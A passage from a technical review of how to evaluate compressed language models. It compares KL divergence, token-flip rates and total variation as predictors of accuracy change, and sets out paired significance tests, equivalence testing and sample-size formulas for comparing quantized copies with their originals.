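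At first sight this conflicts with Nikolić and colleagues' finding, because Helcig and colleagues also describe accuracy as falling in a nearly straight line as KL divergence grows:

$$\text{share of accuracy kept} \approx 1 - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

One benchmark run is enough to estimate the slope $\alpha$ for a model. For example, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B made with QTIP, another quantization method, had a KL divergence of 0.0172 and kept 97.94% of the original's accuracy. The lost fraction is 0.0206, so $\alpha$ is about 0.0206 / 0.0172 = 1.2. To keep 99%, a copy of this model would need a KL divergence of about 0.008 or less.

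Their other results show that KL divergence and benchmark accuracy are only loosely related when a compressed copy stays close to the original. One 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B had a KL divergence of 0.0150 and kept 99.5% of the original's accuracy, while another had 0.0244 and kept 99.9%. For Qwen3-8B, a 5.70-bit copy with a KL divergence of 0.0023 kept 99.3%, but a less faithful copy at 4.72 bits kept 100.3%. Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" in this range.

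The two studies thus describe the same flat region. A copy very close to the original will probably score well, but a somewhat larger distance is poor evidence that it will score badly. Helcig and colleagues note that a distribution-lossless copy is also task-lossless, but a task-lossless copy need not be distribution-lossless. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the 12 Devstral copies and two Qwen copies with a KL divergence below 0.01 are all in the near-original groups, but many copies above 0.01 scored just as well.

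A KL divergence of 0.01 shouldn't serve as a general pass mark, though. Helcig and colleagues counted only the original model's ten most likely tokens, while Nikolić and colleagues' main measure covered the whole vocabulary and used different text. The same KL divergence can reflect quite different amounts of change on different texts. The 0.01 result also comes from random noise, which only approximates the errors of a real quantizer.

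The two groups' recommendations differ more than their findings. Nikolić and colleagues would use distance to reject damaged copies, then choose among the rest by size, speed and tests on the intended task, because distance stops predicting the score. Helcig and colleagues would use distance to find differences that benchmarks miss, since the scores stop distinguishing the copies.

They have one good example of such a difference, the length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, each run three times, the 16-bit model and the 5.70-bit copy both used 2,051 tokens of reasoning on average. The 4.72-bit copy used 2.2% more and a uniform 4-bit copy 2.9% more, although both scored slightly higher than the original (94.7% and 94.6% against 94.1%). The increase remained on problems that the original and the copy both solved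 in every run.

An accuracy test would miss this extra reasoning, but the increase is small, and the 4.72-bit copy more than makes up for it by writing about 11% more tokens a second than the 5.70-bit one. For Llama-3.3-70B, Helcig and colleagues needed 6.55 bits per weight (about 57 GB) to reach the stricter faithfulness standard, but only 3.59 (about 31 GB) to keep 99% of the accuracy.

### The same distance, very different damage

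All of Nikolić and colleagues' copies were quantized files in the GGUF format. A comparison of two pruning methods suggests that distance from the original model is an even weaker guide to accuracy when the compression methods differ. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tests both methods on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight are. On GSM8K, both pruned copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 and nearly the same token flip rate, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and Wanda raised it by 4.8.

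Teacher forcing makes such a result possible, because the copy never continues from its own choice when that choice differs from the given text. Choosing "so" over "therefore" counts as one token flip, and so does choosing 7 over 8, but only the second is likely to make the answer wrong. Many token flips are harmless. Helcig and colleagues read all 124 token flips that their 5.70-bit copy of Qwen3-8B made in 6,531 tokens of text, and judged every one a matter of wording, formatting or punctuation.

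Felicio reports the comparison in a single sentence, for one model, and does not give the number of problems. The 4.8-point gain from deleting weights looks partly like luck, but the 33.3-point loss is too large to be luck on any test of reasonable length. The comparison also falls outside the region where Nikolić and colleagues found distance uninformative. Their Qwen copies with a KL divergence of about 0.10 scored between 69.5 and 71.4, not far below the average for near-original copies, and distance ordered the heavily compressed copies well. But distance may order copies well only when they were made in similar ways, so a pruned copy and a quantized copy at equal distance may not have lost the same amount.

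### Uses that need the same answers

A changed answer can cause problems even when it is better than the original. Felicio mentions stored answers and regression tests. A company may store the original model's answers and reuse them when a question is repeated. After it switches to a compressed copy, customers get a mixture of old and new answers, which may contradict each other. In a regression test, engineers run a new version of their software on a fixed set of prompts and compare the results with saved ones. Someone has to check every difference, and a newly correct answer takes as long to check as a newly wrong one.

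In the earlier example with 200 questions, suppose half of the 20 flips were gains. The score would not change, but the engineers would have 20 answers to review, and ten answers that used to be right would now be wrong. A customer who relied on those ten answers doesn't benefit from the ten gains. The correctness agreement that Rababah and colleagues proposed suits this customer because it equals the original model's accuracy minus the share of answers lost, so gains can't offset losses.

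Speculative decoding depends most directly on how closely one model matches another. A small or compressed model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the original checks them. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the original rejects. Even a good token slows generation if it is rejected, because the original has to supply its own. The final text is as good as the original's, so the draft model's benchmark score matters only as far as it reflects how often the two models agree. When both models can run on the real prompts, Felicio recommends counting the changed tokens directly, since this takes no more computing than calculating a divergence.

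## Telling a real change from random variation

Nikolić and colleagues measured a 1.4-point gap between two nearly identical copies of Devstral, which could reflect a real difference between the files or chance variation in one benchmark run. Many of the losses researchers attribute to 4-bit compression are about that small, so judging a compressed model often depends on how well the test separates a real change from chance. The comparison is much more precise when it pairs the two models' answers to each question.

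### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the compressed model gets 680. An ordinary test of two proportions treats the scores as if each model had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions. The difference then has a standard error, its typical error from chance, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.69 \times 0.31}{1000}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. Two equally good models would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time (p ≈ 0.33), so this test finds no evidence of harm.

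The calculation allows for the possibility that one model drew easier questions, which can't happen here. Say that the compressed model lost 45 answers and gained 25. On the other 930 questions both models were right or both were wrong, so those questions don't favour either one. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 70 changed answers. If compression made the model neither better nor worse, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With $b$ lost and $c$ gained answers, the test computes

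$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(45-25)^2}{70} \approx 5.7$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.02. A split as uneven as 45 to 25 would turn up in only about one in fifty sets of 70 coin tosses.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted this test for compressed models. Their version tests only whether the compressed model is worse, which halves the p-value in the example to about 0.01. This one-sided test is reasonable if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. They also show that when the two models are equally accurate, the variance of the difference in their scores is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. With accuracy around 50% and a flip rate of 10%, ignoring the fact that both models answered the same questions makes the standard error look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

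Kübler and colleagues criticise Dutta and colleagues for calling accuracy changes of 0 to 2 points negligible without considering sampling error, and Dutta and colleagues' own figures support the criticism. On the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-2-70B lost 0.78 points and flipped 5.65% of the answers. The paired standard error is 0.20 points, so the loss is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0001). An unpaired test would give p ≈ 0.18. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-13B flipped slightly more answers but lost only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance.

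Because questions on which the models agree don't affect the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out those that are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU-Pro by almost half and kept most of the questions that did flip. Scores on the shortened test can't be compared with published ones, but testing for harm takes about half as much compute.

### How large the change could be

Researchers often use a paired bootstrap to estimate the size of a change, which a p-value doesn't measure. The software draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' answers to each drawn question together and computes the difference in accuracy. After repeating this perhaps 10,000 times, it reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. In the example, this interval runs from about −3.6 to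 −0.4 points. If the software drew the two models' answers separately, the interval would run from about −6.1 to +2.1 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions because a simple formula gives the same answer. Here the paired standard error is 0.83 points, and 2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.83 reproduces the interval. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated statistics, such as a ratio of two refusal rates.

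Suppose that a different copy loses 60 answers and gains 60. Its churn, the share of questions whose label changed, is 12%, but its shift, the change in the overall rate, is zero. McNemar's test gives p = 1 even though 120 answers changed, because equal numbers changed in each direction. The test checks only for a shift, so a low p-value is evidence of one, but a high p-value is not evidence that the answers stayed the same.

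### Showing that two models are equivalent

A high p-value isn't good evidence of equal accuracy. A test with very few questions almost never finds a significant difference, so a developer who took "no significant difference" to mean "equally accurate" could get that result by using fewer questions.

Equivalence testing assumes that compression caused a meaningful change and requires evidence against that assumption. The developer first sets a margin, the largest change that wouldn't matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain larger than the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the models are equivalent within that margin. The same check is whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

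For the copy with 45 lost and 25 gained answers, the 90% interval runs from −3.4 to −0.6 points, so the copy is equivalent to the original within 5 points but not within 2. It is also significantly worse than the original. These findings don't conflict, because a loss can be real and still be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, found the same pattern. The difference between the languages was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models that scored above the floor were equivalent within 10 points.

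A 10-point margin would be useless for most compressed models, which rarely lose that much. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a 3-point margin on a 100-point scale by comparing it with the spread of the scores (it is about a fifth of that) and with the usual disagreement between human raters. Someone buying a compressed model might instead set the margin by asking how many extra mistakes they would accept to save the memory.

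It also helps to report the smallest margin at which a model passes an equivalence test. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired items to test whether models were equivalent to GPT-5.2. One model passed with a 5-point margin, while GPT-4.1 needed a 12-point margin. The first model's pass is some evidence of equivalence because GPT-4.1 failed the same test at 5 points.

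An equivalence test on accuracy does not measure churn. The copy with 60 lost and 60 gained answers has a 90% interval of −1.8 to +1.8 points, so it passes even at a 2-point margin, although one in eight of its answers changed. Where each decision matters, the developer can limit the number of changed decisions directly. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) proposes a way to do this in hospitals. The quantized model acts alone only on cases where its decision should match the 16-bit model's, up to an error rate fixed in advance, and it escalates the rest. The guarantee covers agreement with the 16-bit model, not medical correctness, so the quantized model can still repeat the original's mistakes.

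### How many questions a margin needs

The number of questions depends mainly on churn. If the true shift is zero, a test at margin $m$ with churn $c$ needs about

$$n \approx \frac{c\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{m^2}$$

questions to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The 1.645 holds the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, and the 1.28 provides the 80% chance of success. A copy that really is a point worse needs more questions, because its interval sits closer to the edge of the margin.

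| Churn | 2-point margin, no true change | 2-point margin, true loss of 1 point | 5-point margin, no true change | 5-point margin, true loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,070 | 3,090 | 170 | 200 |
| 10% | 2,140 | 6,180 | 340 | 400 |
| 12% | 2,570 | 7,410 | 410 | 480 |
| 20% | 4,280 | 12,360 | 690 | 810 |

A few hundred prompts are enough for a 5-point margin, but a 2-point margin requires thousands. The copy with 12% churn passed at 2 points with only 1,000 questions because its gains and losses happened to balance exactly. A copy with the same churn and no true shift would pass this test only about one time in seven.

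Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated similar numbers for well-known benchmarks from the churn in 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its quantized copy. The typical churn was 14.0% on MMLU, 7.7% on GSM8K and 4.8% on GPQA. GPQA therefore needs only about a third as many questions as MMLU, although its questions are harder.

Singh's counts are too low, however. The formula uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28. The smaller value would be right if the interval could extend past the margin on only one side, but when there is no true shift it can do so on either side. The test then has about a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%. With the correction, Singh's 2,164 questions for MMLU at a 2-point margin become about 3,000, and the 1,184 problems for GSM8K become about 1,640. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so a full run would often be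 too small to show that the change is within the margin.

A separate calculation gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference. In Miller's example, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between two models requires 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences, which corresponds to a churn of about 11%. (Miller's stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 and about 730 questions.) At 11% churn, detecting a 1-point loss would take nine times as many questions as detecting a 3-point loss, or almost 9,000.

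### What varies without compression

Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The software always picked the most probable token, so in theory every answer should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

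The cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the sum is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The result depends on the order of the additions, and on a graphics processor that order depends on the batch, the group of requests the server handles together. The batch depends on how busy the server is, which users can't control, so to them the answers seem to vary at random.

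A common explanation for the variation is that a processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part when a model is writing text, since the same batch always gives the same result. When the researchers rewrote the main operations to add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with an improved version of their rewrite. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same idea into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

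Random variation can be large enough to matter in a compression study. Kübler and colleagues note that answers often flip even without compression. They cite Yuan and co-workers, who found that the accuracy of reasoning models shifted by up to 9% under changes that should have had no effect. Tiny differences, like rounding errors, can grow more over a long chain of reasoning.

Sampling tokens at random adds more variation because the model can give different answers to the same question. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging its scores. In a simple case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

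Many studies avoid sampling noise by always taking the most probable token. Miller advises against this unless users will run the model that way. With this method, a drop from 51% to 49% in the probability of the right answer lowers the score on that question from 1 to 0. This counts as an answer flip even though no user would notice the change, while a drop from 95% to 55% leaves the score at 1.

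Grading is another source of error. Suppose a judge, such as another language model, mislabels 5% of replies at random. Even if no true label changed, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the prompts would appear to have changed. Real judges may well err this often. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) had a second model relabel 11,470 items, and its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them. Software that marks answers by fixed rules can also make mistakes. Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one 16-bit model's text, and the model's measured GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

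These errors affect shift and churn differently. Random mistakes can raise or lower a shift, and they tend to average out over many prompts. Churn can't fall below zero, so on a model that hasn't changed, every random mistake adds to it. A churn figure therefore needs a null comparison, the same measurement made on a change that shouldn't matter, such as a repeated run or an 8-bit copy. Hooker and colleagues' 16-bit image classifiers served this purpose, as did the 8-bit chat models in Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), where 3% to 10% of the judged labels changed with no significant shift. If a 4-bit copy changes 12% of labels and the 8-bit copy changes 10%, rounding to 4 bits probably did little more than any small disturbance would.

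Compression results can vary too, because they depend on which passages go into the tuning text. Singh compressed models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using the same samples for both methods, and repeated this with five different draws from the same collection. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ, a gap of 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one copy was right and the other wrong. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the draw could change which method scored higher. The choice of passages may also explain some of the disagreement between Lee and colleagues and Kurtić and colleagues over which method is better.

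### Related questions and many tests

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get a dozen questions wrong at once. Miller handles this by adding up the differences within each passage before squaring them. If $d_i$ is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise, and $\bar d$ is their average, the standard error of the shift is

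$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{passages}} \Big(\sum_{i \in \text{passage}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Five answers lost on one passage add about 5² = 25 to the sum under the square root, while five lost on separate passages add about 5. For a single model's score on DROP, Miller found that correcting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error became 1.88 times as large. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so counting 1,000 questions asked three times as 3,000 results would make the test look more precise than it is.

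Testing many tasks at once makes a false alarm more likely. If a copy is exactly as good as the original on 20 independent tasks and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. The p-value of 0.02 from the first example would be significant alone but not as the smallest of five, where the threshold is 0.01. *XREPOTEST* (2026) uses this correction on 90 comparisons between models that write software tests, and 56 remain significant.

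Holm's method controls the risk of even one false alarm, which can be too strict for a broad search. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant, and *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies it to 408 comparisons together. A developer who needs a compressed model to be equivalent on every task needs neither correction, because every test has to pass and one lucky result isn't enough to support the claim. With 20 tests, though, a model that is equivalent on every task can still fail one by chance.

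Another approach is to combine the benchmarks into a single decision. Kübler and colleagues offer ways to do this, and their software works with the LM Evaluation Harness, a program many compression studies already use. When they quantized the KV cache and the attention calculations of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by only 0.79% over several datasets, but by the paired test, an equally good model would have had less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing that much. A combined result is good at detecting a small general loss but, like any average, can hide a large loss on one skill.

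### What published compression studies do

Kübler and colleagues observe that most compression papers only list accuracy scores. Singh looked for stronger evidence behind 17 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from method papers, model cards and model-serving companies' documentation. One claim did not meet the inclusion rules. For the other 16, no source stated a margin in advance or released the individual answers on the tasks behind the claim. Ten claims used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of accuracy recovered.

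Test size was a smaller problem. Eleven of the claims gave enough detail to check, and only one of those used fewer questions than Singh's formula required for a 2-point margin, though others might also fall short under the corrected formula. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and sixteen claims are too few to show how common these gaps are across the field.

The 1,707 published comparisons show how often existing tests could have supported such a claim. They come from users' quantized copies of 2023-era models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and from Red Hat's copies of Llama-3.1. Singh paired the answers only where both models had received the same prompt. He could not do this for some leaderboard models because the original and the copy had been scored on different questions.

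| | Users' copies of 2023-era models | Red Hat's copies of Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different (p < 0.05) | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The newer copies changed about a third as many answers as the older ones. But in both groups, most comparisons used too few questions to show either harm or equivalence. Many cover only one part of a benchmark, such as a single MMLU subject with 198 questions. Singh didn't correct the table's p-values for the number of tests, so chance alone could make 5% of comparisons look significantly different, and only slightly more of Red Hat's do (6.1%).

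Some recent work uses these methods. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether small models compressed to the GGUF format can still define rare words. It uses McNemar's test to compare each compressed model with its original on the same 429 words. In a second test, the models answered three times per word, and the paper averages the three answers into one score per word before the statistical analysis so that the repeats don't count as extra evidence.

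## Which measure of distance tells how many decisions changed

Paired tests need both models' answers to the same questions. Someone choosing between published copies often has only a KL divergence for each, and the publishers may have measured it on different texts. Felicio investigated how many changed decisions a given KL divergence implies. A decision here is the token a model ranks first at one position, so each token flip is one changed decision.

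Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of change were plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT, Wanda, magnitude pruning, KV-cache quantization, removal of layers and random noise added to the weights. The texts came from five collections: GSM8K, MMLU, a mixture of GSM8K with MMLU in machine-translated Portuguese, continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and Wikipedia articles. The original model wrote all the text except the articles, always choosing its most probable token. Each copy then predicted every token of the same text from the tokens before it, a procedure called teacher forcing.

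### The square-root law

Compression changes the logits at a position by small amounts $\Delta z$. Whether the top token flips depends on the gap between the two leading tokens' logits, and on how far compression shifts that gap:

$$g = z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}, \qquad \Delta g = \Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2$$

The token flips when the shift is negative and larger than the gap. If the disturbance to the logits doubles, the shift doubles too. KL divergence behaves differently. It is at its lowest when nothing has changed, so it starts out flat, like the bottom of a bowl, and grows with the square of the disturbance:

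$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\Delta z)$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, so their logits differ by 0.08. Raising the second token's logit by 0.1 flips the decision and gives a KL divergence of 0.00125. Raising it by 0.2 flips the same decision but gives a KL divergence of 0.005, four times as much.

The flip rate over a whole text depends on how many positions have a small gap. Suppose 2% of positions have a gap below 0.1, and the copy shifts every gap by 0.1, half of them towards zero and half away from it. Then 1% of the tokens flip. With shifts of 0.2, about 4% of positions are within reach and 2% flip. If $\rho$ is the share of positions per unit of gap near zero and $s$ is the average size of the shift,

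$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, s, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \propto s^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The conversion factor $\kappa$ depends on the model and the text.

The measurements came close to this law. For each pair of model and text, Felicio fitted the power of KL divergence that best predicted the flip rate, and the fitted powers ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. The power was reliably different from one half in 30 of 52 pairs, so the law is a good approximation but not exact. At positions with small gaps, a median of 50.4% of the shifts went towards a flip, which supports the assumption that shifts go both ways equally often. Within one pair, all nine kinds of change fell on nearly the same curve. Layer removal departed the most, flipping about 5.5% fewer tokens than the curve fitted to the other methods predicted.

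The law holds for KL divergences between about 0.001 and 0.25, which covers most copies with 4 or more bits per weight. Above that range, flips grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence. At 2 bits, KL divergence reached 8 to 18 and the copies changed 94% to 100% of their decisions.

A reduction in KL divergence overstates the reduction in changed decisions (flips). Flips grow with the square root of KL divergence, so a method that halves KL divergence cuts flips by only 29%. Felicio checked this on versions of Gemma 3 that Google had trained for 4-bit rounding. Compared with rounding the ordinary models directly, these versions had 29% to 57% as much KL divergence from the ordinary models, but 55% to 77% as many flips.

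### Why the same KL divergence means different things

The conversion factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across model-text pairs. A KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean flips on anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the tokens. Changing only the text changed $\kappa$ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 in the nine models that Felicio tested on all four collections of model-written text.

Most of this variation comes from averaging. Flips at each token follow the square root of that token's KL divergence, but published figures average KL divergence over all tokens first. Compare two invented copies on a text of 100 tokens:

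| | KL divergence at each token | Average KL divergence | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.01 at all 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Copy B | 1 at one token, 0 at the other 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both copies would report 0.01. Copy A disturbs every token a little and so can flip many close decisions, while copy B can flip only one. A few badly disturbed tokens dominate the average, but each of them can flip only once. Felicio measures how evenly KL divergence is spread with the ratio

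$$J = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sqrt{D_t}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_t}}$$

where $D_t$ is the KL divergence at token $t$. The ratio is 1 for copy A and 0.1 for copy B.

$J$ was 0.38 on GSM8K, where most tokens in a worked mathematics solution are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. $J$ was 0.75 on Wikipedia articles, where many words could come next at most positions. With Felicio's median values for the other factors, a KL divergence of 0.01 would correspond to flips on about 1.8% of tokens on GSM8K and 4.4% on Wikipedia. The unevenness that $J$ measures accounts for about 70% of the variation in the conversion factor.

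Averaging the square roots instead of the divergences would remove this problem, but publishers rarely do so.

### Total variation

Total variation grows in direct proportion to the disturbance at every token, so averaging it avoids the distortion that a square root would introduce. Its average is also close to the flip rate. When only two tokens compete, the total variation at a position is about $p_1 p_2\,|\Delta g|$. Averaged over positions whose gaps are spread evenly, this comes to $\frac{1}{2}\rho s$, the flip rate from the square-root law.

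Real texts differ from that simple case. Small gaps between the top two tokens are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips relative to total variation. The probabilities of other tokens also change, which increases total variation without adding many flips. These effects nearly cancel because both grow when the model is uncertain about the next token.

Across all 802 copies, the median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of tokens flip, usually between 2.7% and 3.9%. The median ratio was 1.00 on GSM8K and 1.21 on Wikipedia articles. Felicio also predicted the ratio by simulating random noise in the original models' logits, without using any measured flips, and the median error was about 3%. The ratio seems to depend mainly on how the original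 model spreads its probabilities, so it should hold for any compression that changes the logits in roughly the same way as random noise.

Helcig and colleagues based their expected acceptance rate on total variation for a similar reason, because they find the size of a KL divergence hard to interpret. *SHq* (2026), a paper on quantization, already reports both measures, which helps because they can rank compressed copies differently. Helcig and colleagues' 5.70-bit copy of Qwen3-8B had a KL divergence of 0.0023 and an acceptance rate of 99.0%, while their 5.59-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL divergence of 0.004 and an acceptance rate of 99.4%. The Qwen copy is therefore closer to its original than the Llama copy is by KL divergence, but not by total variation.

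The ratio of flip rate to total variation is not always near one. The Qwen copy's flip rate was 1.9%, almost twice its total variation of 1.0%. The two figures may come from different text. Ties may also contribute, because 16-bit numbers are coarse enough that the two leading logits can be exactly equal. In Felicio's experiments, they were equal at a median of 1.16% of positions, and ties caused most of the flips in the copies closest to the original.

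### Comparing two published numbers

Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure gave the smaller distance to the copy that had changed more decisions:

| Pairs compared | KL divergence wrong | Total variation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

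Within one report that uses a single model and text, KL divergence ranks copies correctly. When a buyer compares figures from different reports, the ranking will still be right nine times out of ten. But many of those comparisons are between copies with very different flip rates, and choosing between two good copies is harder.

An absolute scale for KL divergence would make such comparisons easier. Kishino, Takase and colleagues tried to provide one (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, 2025). They recorded the probability each model gave to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and used the differences between models to estimate KL divergence in bits per byte of text. The same small model trained from different random starting points differed by a median of 0.12, and a model before and after fine-tuning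 by 0.40. An 8-bit copy differed from its original by 0.44, a 4-bit copy by 0.49, and two models picked at random by 2.2.

The quantization figures look much too high. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token, the unit used elsewhere here. That is about 200 times what Dutta and colleagues measured for an 8-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama-2-13B, and more than four times what Nikolić and colleagues found for their worst Qwen copy, at just over 2 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures are also nearly equal, whereas in Felicio's experiments with plain rounding, median KL divergence rose from 0.0009 at 8 bits to 0.108 at 4.

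Part of the reason may be that the estimate squares differences over whole passages, so a few odd passages can dominate it, and that it is accurate only when two models are close. Kishino and colleagues also found that 8-bit quantization moved eight Llama-2 models in almost the same direction, which they took as a sign that it causes a structured change. A shared difference in how the software ran the original and quantized versions could also produce this pattern.

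Even with better numbers, the scale would hold only for similar text. Kishino and colleagues got almost the same values for training checkpoints when they used a second sample of the Pile, but they did not test other kinds of text, where the averaging effect would alter how many changed decisions each value corresponds to.

### A guarantee for single tokens

The ratio near one is an observed regularity, but one link between token flips and the top margin is exact. Suppose the original ranks token $i$ first and the copy ranks token $j$ first, so that $Q(j) \ge Q(i)$. The original's top margin $\delta$ is at most $P(i) - P(j)$, and

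$$P(i) - P(j) \;\le\; [P(i) - Q(i)] + [Q(j) - P(j)] \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}$$

When compression changes the top token from $i$ to $j$, $i$ can't lose more probability than the total variation, and $j$ can't gain more. A flip therefore requires a total variation of at least $\delta/2$ at that position, where $\delta$ is the gap between the original model's top two probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.40 and 0.36, a total variation of 0.02 could be enough. If they are 0.85 and 0.09, a flip needs at least 0.38. Felicio checked the rule at 2.76 million flipped tokens and found no exception.

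*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the top token can't change if the KL divergence at that position is below $\delta^2/2$, which is 0.0008 for the first example and 0.29 for the second. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that the inequality also holds for averages over a text. The bound can be loose. Helcig and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 0.028 for a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a total variation of up to 0.118, but the measured value was 0.062.

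Applied to a whole text, the guarantee allows far more flips than real compression causes. Let $F(h)$ be the share of positions where the original's top margin is below some threshold $h$. Then

$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h}$$

If 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.02, up to 30% of the tokens could flip, although about 2% would be typical. In Felicio's data, the typical copy had 16% as many flips as the formula allowed. A developer can use the guarantee to show that a particular confident decision is safe, but the measured ratio gives a much better estimate of the total number of flips.

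### Predictions that failed

Most of these results came from analyses that Felicio developed while looking at the data, but Felicio tested some of them more strictly. Before generating a new collection of Python solutions to 256 programming tasks, Felicio wrote down and time-stamped five predictions for each model. All eight models, however, came from the main study.

| Prediction for text made of code | Models where it held |
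|---|---|
| Flips grow with KL divergence to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| The median ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Every kind of compression stays within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |
| The ratio of total variation to the square root of KL divergence, averaged per token, stays between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| $J$ predicts the conversion factor $\kappa$ to within 15% | 3 of 8 |

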